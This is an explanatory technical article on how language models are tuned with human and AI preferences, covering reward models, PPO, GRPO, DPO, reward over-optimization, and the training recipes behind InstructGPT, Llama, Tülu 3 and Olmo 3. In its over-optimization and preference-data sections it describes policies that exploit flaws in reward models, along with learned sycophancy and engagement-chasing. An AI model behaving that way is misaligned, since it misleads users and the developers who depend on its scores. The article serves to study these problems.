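# Preference tuning and reward models in frontier language-model training

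## How human preferences become a training signal

Preference tuning is a late stage of language-model training in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two or more answers is better. By this stage the model already writes fluent text and usually follows instructions, and the tuning pushes it towards answers that people find more helpful, safer or better worded. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the forerunner of ChatGPT, made the method widely known, and most developers of large models have since used some version of it. Developers vary widely in how much they publish about this stage, and those with the strongest models publish the least.

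The judges may be people or other models. A training run may produce millions of answers, more than people can judge, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what the judges would prefer, and use its scores in place of their judgments. Companies' practices differ largely in how they obtain such scores and what they do with them.

### From predicting text to comparing answers

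A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the resulting model as assigning a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text, so one can calculate how likely the model is to write any complete answer to a given prompt. The later stages of training adjust these probabilities.

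All training after this point is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates chosen example answers. Good examples are expensive, and a fixed set does not adapt when users' wishes change. More fundamentally, qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness have no single correct example to imitate, a problem Liu and colleagues also raise.

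Preference data avoids this problem. Each record holds a prompt, two or more answers, and a note of which answer the judge preferred. One reason to collect such data is that comparing answers is easier than writing good ones, and far easier according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparing is also easier than grading. If annotators grade answers from 1 to 5, two answers may both deserve a 3 even though an annotator would readily pick one over the other, and one annotator's 3 may be another's 4. A comparison needs no common scale. Annotators do often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training on it.

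A comparison records which answer an annotator preferred, but not why, or whether either answer was good. Lambert observes that the winner is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised the user to check a current source. The annotator preferred the second reply, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. A reward model trained on many such labels may learn to reward length or caution along with accuracy. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth) among the biases that pass from preference data into finished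 models.

Preference data also loses some of its value when the model changes. Models differ in how they write, so developers want comparisons between answers from the model in training or a close relative, which practitioners call "on-policy" data. Lambert says a smaller contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and that much of the early data is likely to be discarded. These costs partly explain why many teams turn to AI feedback, in which a model supplies the preferences. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

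### Scores from comparisons

A reward model turns wins and losses into numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

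The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the difference is 0 and the model predicts that judges will prefer A 50% of the time. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the prediction rises to about 73%.

In training, the scores are unknown and the verdicts known, so developers run the formula backwards. They look for the scores under which the recorded verdicts would have been most probable, which means making the following loss as small as possible on average:

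loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that won, y_l the answer that lost, and r(x, y) the score that the reward model gives to answer y. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the human prefers A and 1.31 when the human prefers B. The gradient with respect to each score is also larger when B wins (0.73 in magnitude, against 0.27 when A wins), so training adjusts the scores most for pairs that the reward model currently ranks wrongly.

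The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues explain that, in the simplest version, this number is a weighted sum of the features the network computes for the prompt and answer together (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 7B). Fitting the weights then amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. In practice, developers train the whole network.

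In this set-up, only differences in score between answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 on a cooking question and a score of 1 on a legal question do not show that the first answer is better. The model also gives each answer a single score, whoever is judging. If 73% of people always prefer A and 27% always prefer B, the fitted scores are the same as if every person chose A 73% of the time. Liu and colleagues treat this variety among annotators as one of the main statistical problems of the field, and the basic loss does not address it.

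Some tasks can be scored with a direct check instead of a prediction of a judge's opinion. For example, a mathematical answer can be compared with a known result, and a program can be run against unit tests. A reward from such a check is called a verifiable reward, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is abbreviated RLVR. The same checks can also produce preference data without a human judge. For instance, a correct solution can serve as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser, or a program can confirm that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. But a check covers only what someone has managed to specify, so the one for the poem doesn't measure whether the poem is worth reading.

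### What the training maximizes

Once there is a reward, the obvious plan is to change the language model (now called the policy) until its answers score as high as possible. Taken literally this works badly, because a reward model is an imperfect guide and the policy can drift into strange answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it started. For a given distribution of prompts, they look for the policy π that maximizes

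E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward: the average score r(x, y) over prompts x and over answers y that the policy π writes in response. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, typically the model as SFT left it. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single prompt it is the average, over answers that π writes, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that π gives to answer y. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference model rarely gives. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The constant β, a positive number that the developer picks, sets the price of each nat. (Liu and colleagues write τ for it.)

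This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this definition into the objective. It becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first part does not depend on π, and a divergence cannot fall below zero, so the maximum comes when π equals π_opt. In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights each by an exponential of its reward.

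Suppose the two earlier answers, A with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1, are the only possible ones, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 0.5. The weights are then e^4 for A and e^2 for B, about 54.6 and 7.4, so the tuned policy chooses A 88% of the time. Its average reward is 1.88 and its divergence from the reference model is 0.33 nats, which gives a total of 1.72 after subtracting β times the divergence. Always choosing A would raise the reward to 2, but it would also raise the divergence to 0.69 nats and lower the total to 1.65. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives a total of 1.5.

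The earlier 73% is the share of verdicts that would favour A, while the 88% is how often the trained model will write A. In this example, the two rates would be equal if β were 1. If β were 0.1, the model would write A more than 99.99% of the time, although more than a quarter of the verdicts would have gone to B. Optimization against a reward model can therefore turn a moderate majority into near unanimity, and the size of this effect depends on β, which is unrelated to the judges.

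### Four uses of a reward model

No one can compute the optimal policy directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so reinforcement learning approaches it by trial. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive this update in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The gradient of the expected reward (the direction in which to change the policy's parameters) equals an average that can be estimated from sampled answers. Each answer contributes the direction that would make it more probable, weighted by its reward. This estimate is very noisy. If all rewards fall between 7 and 9, for instance, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, and the difference between good and poor ones emerges only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline,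 the reward that the policy would usually earn on that prompt, reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. The resulting value is called the advantage, and it is positive for answers better than the policy's norm and negative for worse ones.

The two algorithms that dominate the literature differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from an additional network, the critic, which it trains to estimate the reward still to come at each point in the answer. PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. To restrain each update, it clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further.

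Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method and explains that a critic is omitted because it is typically as large as the policy. For each question, the old policy produces a group of answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The objective averages the clipped product of ratio and advantage over the group, then subtracts β times the divergence from the reference model. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The scores may come from a reward model or a verifiable check. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the policy gets no training signal from the rewards. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't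 change the advantages, which suits a reward model whose scores have meaning only as differences.

Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use the same scores. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the policy on the highest-scoring ones with ordinary SFT. This requires no advantages, clipped ratios or critic. The developer can also read the selected answers before training on them, which is harder in reinforcement learning because scoring and updating run together. Returning the best of n answers without training on it is called best-of-n sampling.

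A reward model can also filter data from other sources, either by discarding the example answers it scores lowest or by selecting which pairs to train on. Using a single cut-off across all prompts makes sense only if scores on different prompts are comparable, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee, so it is safer to rank the answers within each prompt.

Finally, a reward model can help developers choose between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. If every checkpoint answers the same prompts, the arbitrary constants cancel and the average scores are comparable. But the comparison is of little use if the same reward model supplied the training signal, because a policy can raise its score from that model without getting better.

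### Preference tuning without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum by a shorter road. The method comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which begins with the formula for the optimal policy. That formula gives the policy in terms of the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

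r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term looks fatal, since Z(x) is the sum that no one can compute. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What is left contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. Put the policy in training, π, in the place of π_opt, insert the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, and the result is the DPO loss:

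loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The worked example confirms the algebra. The optimal policy moved A from 50% to 88% and B from 50% to 12%. Half the difference between log(0.88/0.5) and log(0.12/0.5) is 1, which matches the gap between the original scores of 2 and 1. The policy's departures from its reference model therefore encode a reward. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this result.

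DPO appeals to developers because they can run it with a file of preference pairs and a training loop much like that of SFT. In the original experiments, it performed as well as or better than existing methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), including those based on PPO, with almost no hyperparameter tuning. RLHF trains a reward model on human preferences and then optimizes the policy against it. The two approaches have the same optimum in theory, but they can produce different policies in practice. In RLHF, the policy generates new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them. In basic DPO, the policy learns only from the pairs in the file, and the loss constrains only the difference between two log-ratios. The loss can therefore fall while the winning answer becomes less probable, as long as the losing answer's probability falls by a larger factor.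 The probability that both lose must then go to answers that no judge has compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how a policy trained this way would behave on unfamiliar prompts compared with one trained on an explicit reward.

### Scores with and without reasons

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they read a prompt and an answer and output one number. This takes little compute because the network runs once over the text and doesn't generate any. Scalar models therefore suit reinforcement learning, which may require scores for a very large number of answers. However, the number doesn't explain the score. If a scalar model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 1, the output doesn't show whether the difference is due to accuracy or length.

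A generative reward model (GenRM) writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or a ranking. On the same pair, it might write that Zuma left office in 2018, that the second answer names the successor, and that the closing advice adds little. It can work through a calculation before judging it, and it can follow a rubric, a written list of criteria that the developer can change without collecting new comparisons. Because the verdict is text, developers cannot simply apply the Bradley–Terry loss to an output number. One common approach is to use reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its verdict matches the recorded preference. This training distinguishes a GenRM from an LLM judge, a language model that is only prompted to grade answers.

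Generating the reasoning takes computing time on every score and does not guarantee a correct verdict. A written justification may be fluent but mistaken, and it may not describe what actually produced the verdict. A GenRM trained on biased comparisons can generate a justification for the longer answer as readily as a scalar model can give it a higher score. The developer mainly gains written reasoning to inspect and a place to put instructions.

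### Over-optimization

Both kinds of reward model only approximate human preferences, so a policy optimized hard enough against either one will eventually diverge from those preferences. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The effect is hard to measure because tracking a policy's true quality throughout training would require an enormous number of human judgments.

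Gao, Schulman and Hilton's classic OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized policies from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score, which the optimization never used.

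The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method. The constant a controls the early rise in R, and b controls the later decline. Under the first curve, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then declines more slowly. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then matched new results at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is stronger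 evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Larger proxies gave a smaller b for both methods, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimization but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. Raising β, the weight on the penalty term in the standard objective, made training settle earlier, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without a penalty. The penalty therefore did roughly what stopping early would have done, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend heavily on their settings.

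Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to the policy producing outputs of a kind the proxy has no data on. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy will keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. This is also a reason to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Assuming the constants stay the same from round to round, splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final gain. All of this concerns small models from 2022 and a gold standard that was itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second kind of error, in which the labels themselves don't match what people want, but their experiment could not detect it.

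They had also found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the divergence that the policy may spend. In their mathematical model, where the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution, the achievable gain grows roughly as

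√(min(log M, K))

The two quantities inside the bracket reflect separate limits on how much the reward can rise. However good its information, a policy that stays within K nats of its starting point can raise its expected reward only in proportion to √K, which accounts for the early climb in the 2022 curves. The data sets the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy can do no better than find the best of them. The best of many draws from a normal distribution improves only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The practical advice is to let K grow in proportion to log M, because a smaller K leaves some of the data's value unused and a larger one lets the policy diverge further than the data can support.

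To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57% for a straight line in M. The evidence for the square root is weaker. A plain logarithm fit that proxy almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy, though the predicted form fit the two larger proxies better with clean labels. Returns diminish steeply under either form. As the data grew 500-fold across the experiment, √(log M) rose only from about 2.5 to about 3.6. The policies were best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers by the optimal-policy formula, so the rule has yet to be tested with human judges and with a policy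 that is itself trained.

Training without a separate reward model does not remove the problem of over-optimization. DPO's log-ratios are an implicit reward that the policy learns from limited data, and the original paper raised the possibility that a slight late decline in its results was another form of over-optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and related methods and found the same rise and fall.

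## InstructGPT and Llama: the reward model as target, then as filter

In 2022, OpenAI used InstructGPT's reward model as a target, training the policy directly to raise its score. By 2024, Meta's Llama 3 team was using a reward model mainly to select good answers for the policy to imitate, without reinforcement learning. Llama 2, which came between them, combined the two approaches. OpenAI and Meta described all three recipes in enough detail to follow the change.

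### InstructGPT

OpenAI had previously used human comparisons to improve models that summarize text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the much wider range of requests that customers submitted through the company's test interface. They hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for how well they spotted potentially harmful text. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers ran SFT on GPT-3 with about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Third, the researchers used PPO to raise the policy's reward-model score on 31,000 prompts, with no new human labels and with the usual KL penalty.

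A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the full set of prompts yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in several separate updates. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update prevented the overfitting.

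The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. A larger one would have needed far more computing time, and its training could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for PPO's critic. To test whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular labellers, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, against 72.4% on the groups used in training. The reward model therefore predicted new labellers' choices almost as often as labellers agreed with one another, which was 72.6% of the time.

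Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt to help it follow instructions. Training the largest InstructGPT with PPO took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But these comparisons used requests like those InstructGPT was trained on, and they don't show that the small model was better in every respect. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

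Preference tuning also made the models worse at some other tasks. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a sensible continuation, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax". Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning by adding a term to the objective:

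γ · E[log π(x)], averaged over texts x from the pretraining data

The constant γ sets how strongly training rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The added term reduced the declines in performance on all these tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, without much change in labellers' preferences. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, worked less well, as it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

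Some of the model's habits probably came from the labelling. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedged answers as a result.

The researchers used the reward model as a training target and also used its scores to choose among versions of the SFT model. This second use was minor in 2022 but became more important in Meta's work.

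### Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's researchers also began with SFT but stopped collecting example answers at 27,540. They had inspected 180 examples and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the ones people wrote by hand. Comparing answers seemed a better use of annotators' time, so Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons.

Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked the strength of their preference on a four-point scale. Meta used these marks in training the reward model, by subtracting a margin m from the difference in scores:

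loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

When annotators clearly preferred one answer, the loss used a large margin, so the reward model had to score that answer much higher than the other to bring the loss down. Accuracy also varied with how clear the preference was. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model picked the annotators' choice in 80.7% of pairs where one answer was marked "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of pairs where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. Its overall accuracy was 63.2%.

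Meta trained a second reward model for safety because helpfulness and safety can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb might help the person asking, but they break the safety guidelines. Each model did better than the other on its own kind of test. Meta used the safety score when a prompt was tagged as potentially risky or when the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. At that cut-off, 89% of the answers flagged in Meta's safety test were unsafe, but the filter caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. The tags therefore mattered, because they applied the safety score even when it was above the cut-off.

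Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to V5. The new batches kept the reward model accurate as the policy's answers changed. Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, with answers from the latest 70-billion-parameter model. After that, it applied PPO to the model produced by rejection sampling. Rejection sampling tries many answers per prompt from a fixed model, while PPO tries one from a model that changes after every update. Meta ran rejection sampling only on the largest model and trained the smaller ones on its selected answers.

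Through V3, each version learned only from answers written by the previous one, which made V3 worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming verse. To fix this, the researchers added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set. They reported a considerable improvement but gave no figures.

The team also used reward-model scores to help choose among candidate models within each round. To guard against over-optimization, they compared these scores with those of another reward model trained on public preference data. They saw no divergence, and suggested that the regular updates might be preventing one. The final results varied with the judge. Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was larger when Meta's own reward models were the judges than when GPT-4 was, though its win rate was above 60% even with GPT-4. Human raters found the two models nearly equal on a different set of prompts,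 which included no coding or reasoning. In *Llama 2*'s report of that evaluation, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

### Llama 3

Meta repeated a simpler procedure six times for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes each round in detail.

At the start of each round, annotators held conversations with several models and compared two answers at each turn. About 82% of these comparisons were on general English topics. Annotators could improve the winning answer by editing it or telling the model what to change, so some prompts had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. The researchers kept only pairs in which the annotator had marked one answer as "better" or "significantly better", then trained a reward model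 on all such pairs collected so far. They left out Llama 2's margin because it helped less as the data grew.

The next step was rejection sampling, in which the best available model generated between 10 and 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts and the reward model selected one. In later rounds, the researchers added instructions about tone, style or format before sampling, so that the reward model selected from answers that already followed them. The selected answers, together with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-written material, formed the data for SFT.

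This way of using the scores limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of 10 answers shifts the distribution about 1.4 nats from the model that wrote them, and choosing the best of 30 shifts it about 2.4 nats. These small shifts can add up over six rounds, but each round also added new human comparisons for training the reward model. SFT started from the pretrained model each round, so much of the progress passed from one round to the next through the data.

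After SFT, the researchers ran DPO on human preference pairs, mostly from the latest batches. The best models from previous rounds had written the answers in these pairs, which kept them close to what the current policy would write. Two changes made DPO more stable. The first was to add an ordinary imitation loss on the winning answer, with a weight of 0.2, because DPO tends to let the winner's probability fall along with the loser's. The second was to exclude formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the end of an answer, from the loss. These tokens occur in both winner and loser, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at once, and the researchers suspected that this conflict was making models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Finally, they averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings, and used the new models to collect the next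 round of comparisons.

Meta tried online reinforcement learning with PPO, which uses answers the model writes during training. It found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Meta also wanted a procedure simple enough to scale, and considered reinforcement learning less stable. It reports the comparison with PPO in only one sentence, so it is hard to judge how well it tuned the PPO runs. The comparison is better evidence about what suited Meta's systems in 2024 than about which method is best in general.

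In this recipe the reward model selected the rejection-sampling winners and helped clean the rest of the fine-tuning data, but it never supplied a reward to the policy. Meta counted an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter, or if a Llama 3 model, prompted as a judge, gave it full marks for qualities such as accuracy and tone. The two methods often selected different examples, and accepting those that passed either one found the most good examples in an internal test. Some difference is expected, because a single cut-off on reward-model scores may partly select examples for their prompts rather than their responses.

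Filtering with a model also caused problems. For code, Meta at first kept only answers to which an LLM judge gave full marks for both correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell because the filter had mostly removed the hard problems, so the researchers revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. They also found that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own generated code did not help and could hurt. Running the code to check it did work. Meta produced about a million synthetic coding dialogues in which the model wrote a solution and tests, was shown any errors and tried again, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Meta did not need a preference model to decide which dialogues to keep, an early sign of the role that verifiable checks would soon play.

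### What Meta has disclosed since

Llama 3 appears to be the last of Meta's flagship models with a full public account of its preference tuning. For Llama 4, released in 2025, Meta gave only an outline. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent synthesis of public material, lists the stages as a light round of SFT, online reinforcement learning, and a light round of DPO. Reinforcement learning was therefore back a year after Meta had set it aside. Meta said that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much. Difficulty also became a major criterion for filtering. Meta removed the half of its training examples that Llama models judged easiest, and 95% of the examples for Behemoth, the largest model in the family, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

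*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a much fuller account. It describes 15 generations of the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, starting from Llama 3.1 and developed between January 2024 and September 2025. Annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were. The researchers discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to favor those features. They trained two 70-billion-parameter reward models on the remaining pairs, one that scores a single answer and one that compares two answers and picks the better. They used only the first in reinforcement learning, but used both to evaluate new versions, which makes it harder for a policy to score well by exploiting the errors of one reward model.

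This recipe used the reward model as both a filter and a target. Each new version went through SFT on freshly selected answers to recent user messages, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These signals were noisy, and the team ended up using only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions, to help select answers for rejection sampling.

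In week-long trials with randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of depth. Over the project, the models' instruction following rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. The user trials are stronger evidence than a reward-model score because they measure what real users did. But higher engagement doesn't necessarily benefit users. Ouyang and colleagues raised this problem in 2022 with the example of a customer who wants to maximize the time people spend on a platform when those people may want something else.

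In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta kept the model closed, a change of strategy. *Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's training data and methods as undisclosed, apart from a few details such as a penalty during reinforcement learning for using too many reasoning tokens. Meta now publishes far more about testing, and its evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1, released that July, is more than 100 pages long.

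Meta disclosed a little more about Muse Glimmer, a smaller model it released with open weights in August 2026. According to Meta's description, carried by IT-Online, post-training combined SFT and on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on general, reasoning, coding and agentic tasks. In on-policy distillation, a model learns to match a teacher's word probabilities on answers the model itself wrote. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, adds that safety training used rewards that penalize policy violations and favour helpful answers to legitimate requests. That resembles the balance Meta sought with two reward models in Llama 2, but the rewards described could equally have come from human preferences, an LLM judge or a set of rules.

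Meta credits work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning for its most capable model, announced in October 2026. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) also compares tasks targeted in post-training with unfamiliar ones, and attributes the model's better performance on the unfamiliar tasks to a larger and stronger base model. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), which announces Meta's newest model, concentrates on benchmarks and prices. Meta appears not to have published which rewards it uses for these models, or how much they still depend on human comparisons.

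## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: measuring what preference tuning adds

Meta described Llama 3's preference tuning step by step but published few figures on how much each step contributed. For Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released the training data, the code and a copy of the model saved after each stage of post-training. Researchers can therefore test the models just before and just after preference tuning.

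### SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning

Tülu 3 is a post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) divides the training into three stages. For the 8-billion-parameter model, SFT used about 939,000 prompts with example answers, and DPO used about 271,000 preference pairs. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program can check, a method the paper named RLVR. These prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. Correct answers earned a reward of 10, and all others earned 0.

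This recipe used a reward model only to set the starting weights of PPO's critic. The researchers kept its scores out of the reward because adding them lowered results on school mathematics and made the average noisier. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 needed no reward model because Ai2 had switched from PPO to GRPO, which has no critic.

For Olmo 3, Ai2 also trained the base models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were turned into Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both went through the same three stages, but the last stage was broader than in Tülu 3. About a fifth of the Think models' reinforcement-learning prompts were general chat, and an LLM judge, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, graded each answer to these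 prompts between 0 and 1. Gains in chat at that stage therefore don't come from verifiable rewards alone.

### Pairs written and judged by models

For each Tülu 3 prompt, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones, and each model wrote an answer. For some prompts, one of the answers came from Tülu 3's own SFT model. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the winner, and a random answer with a lower average became the loser. The team also made about 20,000 pairs without ratings by having GPT-4o relax one of a prompt's constraints and using an answer to the relaxed prompt as the loser for the original.

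The preference labels in both recipes' final data appear to come entirely from models and rules, although people wrote many of the prompts, including a large set from real conversations with chatbots. Ai2 later estimated that the GPT-4o ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, about a fiftieth of the price of a small contract for human labels.

The choice of model judge made little difference. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels. The policies' average scores ranged from 56.6 (with Llama 3.1 70B as judge) to 57.3 (with GPT-4o). This experiment didn't test human labels, which might have given a different result. The closest comparison used two public human-labeled datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Models scored higher when the researchers kept the datasets' prompts but generated new answers and labels with their own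 method. But the answers and the judge changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

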